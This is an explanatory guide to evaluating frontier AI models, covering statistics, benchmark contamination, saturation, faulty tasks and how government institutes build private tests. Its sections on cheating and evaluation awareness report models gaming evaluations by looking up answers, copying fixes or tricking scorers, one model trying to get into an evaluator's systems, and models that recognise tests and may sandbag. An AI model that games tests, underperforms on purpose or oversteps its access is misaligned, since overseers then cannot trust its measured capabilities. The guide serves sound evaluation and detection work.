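Evaluators often want to know whether one model is better than another. The simple method treats the two models' scores as independent, so the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. Evaluators can get more information from the same data than this method provides.

But the models usually answer the same questions, and they tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired comparison makes use of this. For each question i, the evaluator subtracts model B's score from model A's to get a difference, dᵢ. The average of these differences, d̄, is the gap between the models. Its standard error is

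SE_paired = SD_d / √N

where SD_d is the standard deviation of the differences and N is the number of questions. The 95% interval is d̄ ± 1.96 × SE_paired.

Suppose model A solves 225 of 300 tasks and model B solves 210, so A leads by 5 points. The simple method gives a margin of 7.1 points, which is larger than the lead, so the models may be equally good. Now suppose both models solved the same 195 tasks, only A solved another 30, only B solved another 15, and neither solved the remaining 60. The paired margin, calculated from these per-task results in the logs, is 4.3 points, so the interval for A's lead runs from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. This is reasonable evidence that A is better, and it requires no extra testing.

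Pairing also reduces the number of questions an evaluator needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap between these two models, it would need about 1,250 questions with the simple method and about 460 with pairing.

With more than two models, some gaps will look real by chance. Seven models make 21 pairs, and even if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one of the 21 intervals to exclude zero. *evalci* applies standard statistical corrections for this to every pair, including those the evaluator would not otherwise have reported.

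### Why evaluators get different scores

The statistics above account for chance but not for differences in how evaluators run a test. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI noted that the scores it measures on SWE-bench Verified "tend to be lower than those of other evaluators". It thought the likely causes were its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), scaffold and token budget. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and the budget limits how many it can use on a task.

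Epoch AI's version of the test differs from CAISI's in several ways:

| Setting | CAISI | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 498, in runs it reviewed in 2025 | 484 |
| Scaffold | Inspect's built-in agent | A simple loop that reminds the model how many tokens it has left |
| Token budget per task | 500,000 weighted tokens, a unit CAISI defined itself | 2 million, plus 20 million that the model rereads from a cache |
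| Internet access | Allowed, in the runs it reviewed in 2025 | None |

The number of tasks hardly matters. Epoch AI calculated that removing the tasks it excludes would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Internet access can't explain CAISI's low scores either, because it would tend to raise them. This leaves the three causes CAISI suspects, and Epoch AI's experience supports them. When it upgraded its scaffold, sandboxes and token limits in February 2026, scores on the same benchmark rose significantly. It changed all three at once, though, so it is unclear which mattered most.

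UK AISI measured the effect of token budgets more directly by testing up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the usual ones (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro, by about 25%, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

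These experiments also let models submit many answers to one task, and in some runs they got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. That is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, but less so for exam questions. McFadyen and colleagues warn that most of their scores are not directly comparable with published ones, partly because they used at most 100 tasks from each benchmark.

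Onboarding has two conflicting aims. To check its port of a benchmark, the evaluator should copy the published settings, including a small budget. To find out what a model can do, it should use generous settings, especially because newer models gain more from large budgets. The simplest solution is to run the test both ways and label the results, although this costs more.

*SWE-Effi* (2025), a study of coding agents, found that a scaffold's effectiveness depends on the model it is used with, so using the same scaffold for every model will suit some better than others. Abbas and colleagues compared models without special prompts or scaffolds for consistency, but acknowledged that this could also favour some models.

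Discrepancies can also arise when the evaluator runs the model incorrectly. CAISI hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, where a wrong setting could have weakened the model without an obvious failure. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, including those for temperature, maximum answer length and keeping earlier reasoning. It then ran GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and reproduced the result DeepSeek had reported.

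This was a sensible choice of test because the questions need no tools or long agent runs, so a mismatch would have pointed to the way CAISI was running the model. The match makes it harder to blame a faulty set-up for CAISI's less flattering verdict on V4 Pro, but the check could miss faults that appear only in long agent runs, such as the loss of earlier reasoning after many turns. The check also requires a developer's score to reproduce. CAISI noted that the developer of GLM-5.2 reported no scores on cyber benchmarks, so CAISI could not have checked its set-up this way on those benchmarks.

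### Documenting and maintaining the port

Once the port works, its developers document where the data came from, how the scorer works, how they validated the port and where it departs from the original. The documentation should include a table comparing the port's scores with published ones, so that later users can judge whether a difference is new.

Ports keep changing after that. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes labels such as 2-C, in which the number goes up after any change that could affect scores, such as a new prompt, a corrected answer or a repaired scorer. The letter changes when users must run the test differently. If an evaluator tested last year's model on version 1-C and this year's on 2-C, it should rerun the older model before comparing them. Epoch AI did this for key models after its February upgrade, and its main chart now leaves out the earlier results.

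Some changes are outside the maintainers' control. MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, went offline after a copyright notice from the Art of Problem Solving, an education company. Inspect Evals still listed the test, with a warning that its dataset was gone.

By 2026 the maintainers could no longer keep everything in one package, because different benchmarks needed conflicting versions of the same software and thorough checks of each submission took too long. On 8 May 2026 they stopped accepting code for new tests and opened a register instead. Contributors now keep the code themselves and submit a short file that points to one fixed commit. Automated checks confirm that the commit exists, and an AI reviewer checks that the promised test is there and looks for malicious code, such as a program that steals passwords (Inspect Evals).

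The register makes tests easier to share but leaves more of the checking to whoever adopts them. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* shows that, under the old system, a new port needed a quality review, a report on whether it measured what it was supposed to, and an analysis of its logs. The register does not require these, so an evaluator that takes a test from it should do that work itself before relying on the scores. The evaluator should also watch the original code for fixes, because the register keeps pointing to the old commit until someone updates the entry.

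## How public tests lose their value

An evaluator can port a public benchmark perfectly and still get misleading scores, because the benchmark may no longer measure the skill its makers intended. This can happen for five common reasons, which don't all shift scores in the same direction.

| What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores | How an evaluator can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or answers enter the training data | Too high | Check whether the model can recall the tasks, or give it new ones of equal difficulty |
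| Developers tune a model to the test's format | Too high | Change the format |
| An agent looks up the answer during the test | Too high | Read the transcripts |
| Leading models saturate the test | Bunched together near the top | Compare the gaps between models with the margin of error |
| Faulty tasks reject correct answers | Too low | Ask experts to examine the tasks that strong models keep failing |

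### Contamination

Contamination raises a score because the model can recall an answer it would otherwise have to work out. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the tasks and can solve a share p of the others. Its expected score is m + (1 − m)p. If m is 20%, a model that would score 60% without contamination scores 68%, and one that would score 80% scores 84%. The weaker model gains more, so contamination also narrows the gap between models' scores.

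Test leakage is also very common. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, draw on their experience at Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They report that every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over the internet. By that standard, every public benchmark has leaked, and so have many private ones. But the rule doesn't measure how much leakage has raised a particular score, so evaluators need other ways to measure that.

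A canary string is a unique marker, usually a long series of random characters, that a benchmark's makers put in its files. Developers can search for the marker and remove any files that contain it before training. An evaluator can also give a model the first half of the marker and see whether it produces the rest. Nobody could guess the rest, so a model that succeeds must have trained on text that contained the marker.

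Canary strings keep a test out of training data only if developers filter for them, and they protect only the files that contain them. If someone copies a question into a forum post without the string, the filter won't catch it. The real bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified were on the code-sharing site GitHub before the benchmark existed. Checking whether a model can complete the string doesn't reliably show whether it trained on the test. The model may have seen the string on a page that had no test questions, or it may have trained on the test without memorising the string.

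A text-overlap search compares the test with the training data and flags tasks that share a long run of words with it. Government evaluators rarely have the training data, so they usually depend on the developer to run the search and report the results honestly. The search misses translations and paraphrases, and it flags harmless matches such as a famous passage quoted in a question. Requiring a longer match reduces false alarms but causes the search to miss more edited copies. Evaluators can use the same method to check that their own new questions don't resemble something already online.

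An evaluator without access to a model's training data can write a new set of questions that resembles the public one in style and difficulty. The best-known example is GSM1k, which researchers wrote in 2024 to match GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. According to *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026), accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems for models in the Phi and Mistral families, and there were signs of overfitting at nearly all model sizes.

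A twin also gives a rough estimate of how much a model remembers. If the model scores 68% on the public set and 60% on the twin, m is (68 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 20%. The estimate works only if the two sets are equally hard. If every model scores lower on the twin by a similar amount, the new questions are probably harder, whereas a drop in only some models suggests contamination.

A twin is also useful only while it stays unpublished, and it has to be large. For a model that scores about 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two sets of 1,000 questions is 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 public questions and 100 new ones, the margin is about 8 points, so the evaluator could easily miss a moderate amount of contamination.

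For benchmarks made from dated material, such as software flaws, an evaluator can compare tasks from before and after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. LiveBench, for example, supplies newer tasks by regularly taking questions from recent sources. But there are often few newer tasks. Suppose a model solves 70% of 300 older tasks and 55% of 60 newer ones. The gap is 15 points, but its margin of error is almost 14, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 points.

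The newer tasks may also be harder. The evaluator can check this by running another model whose training ended later. If that model does equally well on both groups, difficulty is less likely to explain the first model's drop. Cutoff dates can also be unreliable because developers may add newer data in later stages of training.

### Tuning towards the format

A developer can raise a score without seeing the answers. It can train a model on thousands of similar questions, or try different prompts and settings until the score improves. Some of the gain may be real skill, but the rest comes from exploiting patterns specific to the test, such as every answer being a whole number.

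How much harm this does is unclear. Researchers reused ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, for years. Sculley and colleagues were surprised to learn that models kept almost the same ranking on newly collected photographs. That result is reassuring about rankings, but people expect a language model to handle problems unlike those it trained on, and new photographs of the same kind don't test that.

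Selective reporting makes the problem worse. According to Cruz and Aji, developers tried up to 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published only the best one. Even if all 27 versions were equally good, the best score would be about 4 points too high on average, assuming independent scores with a standard error of 2 percentage points each.

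A twin of a public test in the same format may not reveal tuning, because a model that has learned the format does well on both. The evaluator has to change the format, for instance by asking for written answers instead of multiple choice or by using another scaffold. The new format may be harder for every model, so the evaluator should look for models whose scores drop much more than others'. Even a large drop doesn't show intent, since a developer may have trained on a popular format only because there was a lot of it on the web.

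### Looking up the answer

An agent with internet access may find the answer during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and points out that it can affect even tasks newer than the model, which the model can't have trained on. Comparing older and newer tasks is therefore much less useful if the agent is online.

In late 2025, CAISI published the results of a search of its old evaluation logs for cheating, which it defined as solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. Several AI models reviewed each transcript, using examples of what to look for, the original score and, where available, the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating appeared to have worked.

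On Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, the reviewers found four runs in which a model solved a task using an answer or walkthrough from the web. GPT-5 did this three times and OpenAI's o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI reported that these cases made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs, since the reviewers may have missed some.

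Rates this low would hardly change a score, but they can be much higher for other models. IQuest-Coder-V1's claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%, but it got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. If it couldn't have solved any of those tasks itself, its real score was about 61%.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. All the models in CAISI's Cybench logs tried to guess the secret string that proves a puzzle solved, but none guessed it correctly. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor found that every model tested for cheating had attempted it in at least some cyber tests. One model, given a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly, ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert.

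It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and thinks the way developers train a model matters more. But CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?* describes work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who made impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks are a useful check because any pass must come from cheating, but they may also encourage cheating, since the model has no honest way to succeed.

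Evaluators can't rely on a model's own account of what it did. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either, so reviewers have to examine what the model did as well as what it wrote. Transcripts are good evidence of look-up because downloading a file leaves a record, but they are much weaker evidence of contamination because a model that remembers an answer may simply write it down.

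The simplest way to stop an agent from looking up answers is to disconnect it from the internet. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the centre decided to run its coding tests offline. In its cyber tests, agents can still install software and visit approved websites, because human hackers also need tools and documentation. An evaluator that blocks too much may underestimate what a real attacker could do with the model.

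CAISI also rewrote its instructions. On CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, it had told models not to look up additional information about a flaw. The new rules let models download the target's source code, but not analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. CAISI recommends discarding the affected runs if rule-breaking is rare. If it is common, an AI judge can fail those runs automatically.

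### Saturation

A saturated test may still measure its skill correctly, since a model that scores 98% on sound, uncontaminated tasks can do nearly all of them. But an evaluator also wants to know how much more the model can do and whether it is better than last month's model, and a saturated test can't show either.

A benchmark shows saturation when the gaps between leading models are smaller than the margin of error. On a 100-question test, a model with a true score of 95% has a margin of about 4 points, so an evaluator can't reliably distinguish it from a model at 98%. More questions would narrow the margin, but harder ones would usually help more.

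Saturation can now happen within a year. SWE-Bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark, was designed to have longer and more realistic tasks than SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise may come from contamination or tuning rather than real progress, but it is impossible to tell from the scores alone.

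Mistakes in the answer key can make a test look saturated when it can still separate models. Cruz and Aji describe GSM8k-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8k. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

### Faulty tasks

When a task rejects correct answers, it lowers the scores of good models. Coding benchmarks are especially prone to this because their makers often reuse tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A model that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails. Another task describes one problem with a mathematical function, but its tests also check the fixes for two other problems.

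The gold solver, which submits the official answer to every question, can't find such faults because the official fix passes its own tests. Experts have to compare the tests with the description and judge whether a competent programmer could know what was required. Tasks that strong models repeatedly fail are a good place to start, but reviewers who look only there will miss tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes, which makes scores too high.

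### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to repair a faulty benchmark. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to a task, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. AI companies were soon reporting scores on these 500 with most major releases.

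In 2025, users found that agents could read the official fix in a project's history. The benchmark's leaderboard had published the logs of past runs, so outsiders could check how much this had affected the results.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults.

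That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the leading score. The true ceiling is less certain, because a model can pass some unfair tests with a lucky guess and the engineers didn't examine the other 362 tasks. But there was clearly very little room left for honest improvement.

The faulty tasks also exposed contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not mention. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, so it had information about the real fix that the task did not provide.

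OpenAI then searched for contamination more systematically. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests, and had it prompt three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns. One judge model rated how much each tested model revealed, and another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. All three tested models could reproduce official fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's identification number alone, including the line numbers of the change.

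This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published examples without estimating how much this raised the models' scores. A model might also have learned a fix from the original project without seeing the benchmark, although the effect on its score would be much the same.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. It said that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

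OpenAI soon withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, after an audit in which it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Yet the best model had scored 80.3%, more than the roughly 70% possible if every broken task rejected all answers. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass. On others, models may have guessed or remembered the hidden requirement.

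### Models that recognise a test

An evaluator can avoid much of this by keeping its tasks secret. But secrecy doesn't prevent saturation or cheating, and it can make faulty tasks harder to find because fewer people see them. In CAISI's search for cheating, the highest rate, at least 4.8% of logs, was on its own version of CVE-Bench, which includes private tasks. In one of them, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw to make a server unresponsive. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring software counted that as a success.

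A model can also recognise a test it has never seen, which is called evaluation awareness. The company in the scenario may be obviously invented, or the temptation to misbehave may be too convenient. O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model may then deliberately underperform (sandbagging) or behave more safely than it would in real use. Either would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

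UK AISI covered the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

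A model that considers whether it is in a test doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic tried to measure the effect on behavior more directly by looking at Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company said little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

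Two experiments tried to find out, and their results seem to differ. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick study of a single environment, and its author calls it tentative.

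*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what O'Brien's warning would suggest. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

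The two findings may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and strongly hinted at its purpose. If the purpose matters more, evaluators should worry more about whether a model can guess what a test is for than about whether it suspects a test. They can check this by running a task with and without a stated purpose, and by comparing the results with real use where they have access to it. Searching the model's reasoning for words like "test" takes less work but misses awareness that the model doesn't write down.

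### What a retired public test is still good for

A public test still has several uses after evaluators stop trusting its scores to measure the best models. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but keeps it on its website with many models' scores.

An evaluator can still use a retired test to check that it has set a model up correctly, as CAISI did with GPQA-Diamond. Contamination matters little for this check, because it should affect the same model's answers in the same way on any computer.

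Old tests also help with comparisons over time. A model from 2023 may no longer be available for new tests, so evaluators can compare it with current models only by using tests it has already taken. The comparison is most reliable when both models scored well below the ceiling and finished training before the test was published.

Low scores also remain useful. Contamination and look-up raise scores, so a model that still does badly probably lacks the skill, provided the tasks are sound and the elicitation was good. An old hacking test can therefore still serve as a light first test of a new model.

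Finally, evaluators can use a retired test to practise detecting the problems that led to its retirement. Its answers and many of its logs are public, so an evaluator can use them to check whether a transcript reviewer catches known cases of cheating. If a new model passes a faulty task that no one could solve from the description alone, the evaluator has good reason to look for contamination in the model's other scores.

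## Building a private test

An evaluator that no longer trusts a public test can write a replacement and keep its contents private. It has to do most of the work before there is a model to test, because early access is usually short. Most of the procedure below comes from UK AISI's published account of how it prepares its tests.

### Writing and marking the tasks

Specialists begin with the risk model and write tasks for each skill an attacker would need from an AI system. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but UK AISI learns much more about a model's knowledge from open-ended ones. To test hacking skills, it often uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must find a "flag" hidden in a computer system. A program can mark these by checking whether the agent submitted the right flag.

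UK AISI had not decided whether to focus on narrow tasks or on larger, more realistic ones. Failures on narrow tasks are easier to explain, but realistic tasks give better evidence of danger when a model succeeds.

An open-ended question needs a rubric, which lists what a fully or partly correct answer must contain. Suppose the question is why a yeast culture stopped growing after someone moved it to another room. The rubric might require the answer to name temperature as the likely cause and suggest a way to check it, with half marks for the cause alone. It should also list other acceptable causes, because if the specialists forget one, a model that gives it will lose marks for a good answer.

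A language model then applies the rubric, because experts can't mark thousands of answers in a few days. Before relying on this grader, staff calibrate it: experts mark a sample of answers, and staff revise the grading prompt until the model mostly agrees with the experts.

Some disagreement usually remains, and its effect on scores is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of a model's answers that the experts would pass. If the grader passes a share s of those answers and wrongly passes a share f of the rest, it reports a score of

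q = sp + f(1 − p), so p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Suppose the grader passes 90% of the answers that deserve to pass (s) and 20% of those that don't (f). A reported score of 48% then corresponds to a true score of 40%. The error varies with the true score. A model that deserves 10% gets 27%, and one that deserves 90% gets 83%, so the grader shrinks an 80-point gap to 56 points. The correction works only if s and f stay the same from model to model. A newer model that writes more persuasively may get more undeserved passes, so experts should mark a sample of its answers too.

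### Separate tasks for tuning and scoring

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, but elicitation can also make it look more capable. If staff adjust the prompt until the model does well on a set of tasks and then report its score on those tasks, some of the improvement will be luck. UK AISI therefore uses one set of tasks for elicitation and another for scoring, which machine-learning researchers call a dev/test split.

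Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, whichever prompt it gets. If staff try ten prompts and report the best score, that score will average about 61%. On new tasks, the same prompt would average 50%.

The split leaves fewer tasks for scoring. If an evaluator sets aside 30 of 100 tasks for tuning, the 95% margin of error for this model grows from 9.8 to 11.7 points. The wider margin is usually worth accepting to avoid an 11-point bias.

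A large simulation is harder to split between tuning and scoring because it may be the only one the evaluator has. If the evaluator has the resources to build two, staff could tune their prompts on one and score the model on the other. By early 2026, AISI had two custom-built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks.

### Human baselines

A model's score is hard to interpret unless you know how well people do on the same tasks. UK AISI compares models with experts or beginners, depending on whom the risk model is about. If the worry is that AI could help a beginner, the right comparison is a beginner's score rather than an expert's.

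The evaluator also has to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they get, how to reward good work and how to check that they are paying attention. These choices can change the conclusion. For example, experts who can't look anything up will probably be slower than usual, which makes the model look better by comparison.

An evaluator that times experts on a task makes it look easier than it was if it publishes only the average for those who finished. Suppose five experts try a task. Three finish in 14, 20 and 26 hours, and two give up after 40. The three who finished took 20 hours on average, but the median for all five is 26 hours.

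### Milestones in long tasks

UK AISI wants its tests to show how close a model is to having a dangerous ability. A long task scored only as success or failure shows this poorly, because most models score zero until their scores suddenly jump. The institute therefore gives partial credit or divides the task into smaller parts with milestones.

Suppose a task has 32 consecutive steps and a model has the same chance of completing each step it reaches.

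| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 |

If one model has an 80% chance of passing each step and another has a 90% chance, both would probably fail to finish in ten attempts each, but the second would get about twice as far. Real steps vary in difficulty, so if most attempts end at the same step, that step probably requires a skill the model lacks.

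Milestones don't show what a model could have done later in the task. A model that always gets stuck at step 5 never reaches step 20, even if it could do that step easily. To test later steps, the evaluator needs separate tasks that start partway through.

### Drafting the report in advance

UK AISI designs its experiments, drafts the report and has both reviewed before it starts to set up the new model. It describes this as a form of preregistration, the scientific practice of recording a plan before collecting data. The plan covers:

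- the risk model and earlier research
- the tasks, baselines, scoring and analysis
- the rules for elicitation
- the form of the results, including the kind of headline statements to expect

This saves time during a short testing period and lets research directors and outside advisers find mistakes while staff can still fix them. It also makes it harder to choose a flattering or alarming analysis after seeing the scores.

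The plan leaves out the final prompts and settings because staff can't know what will work until they have the model. This could bias the results, since staff who expect a model to be dangerous may work harder on its prompts than they did on the previous model's. A fixed limit on hours or attempts per model would reduce this bias, but it could also stop staff before they find what works for a model that needs unusual tools.

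### The Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard

UK AISI also takes tests from outside contributors. Black, Arbeid and colleagues, in *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, set out what a test must contain before the institute will add it to its suite for AI systems that act on their own. The document uses the institute's old name, so it probably dates from before February 2025. A submission goes through five steps:

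1. The contributor makes a private copy of a public template.
2. They write the test in Inspect, within the template's file structure.
3. They run the automated checks and fix the test until it passes.
4. They invite a reviewer from the institute into the private copy.
5. After approval, the institute moves the test into its own private repository and takes over its upkeep.

The tasks therefore never need to be made public, although the template and the software are open to everyone. AISI says more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect by June 2026. Outsiders can find bugs in the software used for private tests without seeing the tests.

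Every submission needs a file of structured metadata, notes for future maintainers and a description that contains the institute's canary string. All contributors use the same string, which also appears on the standard's public web page, so a model may be able to complete it without having seen any of the tests.

Scoring must be fully automatic. Black and colleagues recommend a pass-or-fail result as the main score, with other measures for detail. They accept an AI grader that checks whether an answer matches the correct one, but discourage asking a model to rate work on a numerical scale because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.

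Contributors also have to show that the test works. They submit a log in which a person or a leading model completes at least one sample, or at least one from each category if the test has several categories. One solved sample is weak evidence, since the others in its category may still be impossible. Contributors must then run the test on a leading model and read the logs for broken tools and other faults. CAISI recommends that evaluators review transcripts when they create a test and again when they run it on new models, which may find new ways to cheat.

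Under the standard, a test should be hard enough that models will not saturate it within the next 12 to 24 months. This makes it harder to prove that the test works, because if no current model can solve a task, a person has to, and that may take days. The target is also ambitious. In spring 2026, AISI described GPT-5.5 as only the second model to solve one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. By July, four released closed-weight models had solved The Last Ones, according to NIST. Black and colleagues prefer tests whose difficulty an evaluator can raise without starting again.

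They also recommend dividing long tests into subtasks while keeping one task that runs from start to finish. The subtasks help measure skills that a model never gets to show if it gets stuck earlier. If a test depends on a website that may change, contributors should replace the site with a simulation or a fixed copy, so that the same model gets similar scores from month to month.

The standard strongly recommends consulting an expert but doesn't require it. Experts often have their own tools and shortcuts. A contributor who doesn't know about them may leave them out of the test, and an agent will then struggle with something that a real attacker would find easy. It would make sense to require contributors to consult an expert at least once, especially if they are software engineers and not specialists in the risk.

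Some of these tests may have come through a bounty programme that AISI announced on 5 November 2024, for new evaluations and scaffolds that would help it assess dangerous capabilities. A bounty can attract ideas that government staff would not have had, but outside authors, like contractors, know what is in the tests they write.

### Three tests compared

PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and The Last Ones show three ways of building a test. Only the first and third keep their content private.

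| | PortBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Rewrites command-line programs in another programming language | Solves hacking puzzles | Attacks a simulated company network |
| How the test came about | CAISI built it | CAISI selected 285 puzzles from an Arizona State University platform | Experts built the network |
| What it leaves out | Deciding what a program should do | Moving through a whole network | Getting into the network and avoiding defenders |
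| What CAISI or NIST has published | The type of task, the token budget and the use of continuous scores | The number of tasks, their source and the token budget | The number of steps and hosts, the time an expert would need, the token limit and the main limitations |

#### PortBench

In PortBench, the model receives a working command-line program, which people run by typing commands, and has to rewrite it in another programming language. This task suits automatic testing because the original program supplies the answers. If the original counts the words in a file, for example, the evaluator can run both versions on the same file and compare the results.

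CAISI has described PortBench only briefly, but *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a public test with a similar task, shows some of the choices involved. It points out that agents can game a test if they can see the checks, for example by memorising the expected results. Translating a program's internal checks into a new language is also error-prone, so *RepoMod-Bench* runs the same external checks on the old and new programs, however their code is written.

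PortBench uses continuous scores, so a model can earn partial credit for a task. This distinguishes a port that almost works from one that does nothing, but it can also overstate how useful the port is. A program that handles 95% of inputs correctly may be useless to someone who needs the other 5%. CAISI had to leave PortBench out of its comparison of models' costs because its method could not yet handle partial credit.

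PortBench is a weak test of whether a model can design software, because the original program already defines what the new one must do. Contamination is also possible, since many popular command-line programs already exist in several languages and a model may have trained on those versions. CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, but outsiders can't check this without knowing which programs it uses.

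#### CTF-Archive-Diamond

CAISI developed this test using puzzles that other people wrote. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that hacking competitions usually last 24 to 48 hours and that the computers running the puzzles often go offline afterwards. The researchers, at Arizona State, preserve past competition puzzles so that students can keep practising on them. The test's name suggests that its 285 tasks come from this collection.

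Using pwn.college's *CTF Archive* saved CAISI from inventing tasks, but the archive is open source, and players often publish their solutions after a competition. AI researchers have also turned hundreds of puzzles from the platform into a training environment for agents. A model may therefore have been trained on some of the tasks, even though CAISI built the test itself. In its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI named PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test, as the held-out tests, and did not include CTF-Archive-Diamond.

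An evaluator could reduce contamination by changing old puzzles before reusing them, for instance by moving the flaw to another part of the program. Someone would then have to solve each new version to check that it still works, so reusing puzzles would save less work.

#### The Last Ones

The Last Ones covers a later part of an attack. The agent starts with a foothold in a company's network and must work through 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of the network) with about 20 computers in total. NIST says this "would take a human expert roughly 20 hours". The wording suggests an estimate, and NIST doesn't say how many experts tried or finished the simulation.

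Milestones matter a lot in a test this long. Kimi K3, for example, completed the whole attack in only one of ten attempts but reached step 17 on average.

The simulation has no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. NIST therefore limited its conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended systems that the attacker has already entered. A test with active defenders would support stronger conclusions, but it would be harder to repeat because the defenders learn from each attempt.

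### What a government can add, and what it costs

Nothing published about these three tests seems to depend on secret information. A university or company with enough money could have built something similar. A government's main advantage is in deciding what to test. UK AISI notes that detailed risk modelling often requires highly sensitive information about attackers and the paths they might take.

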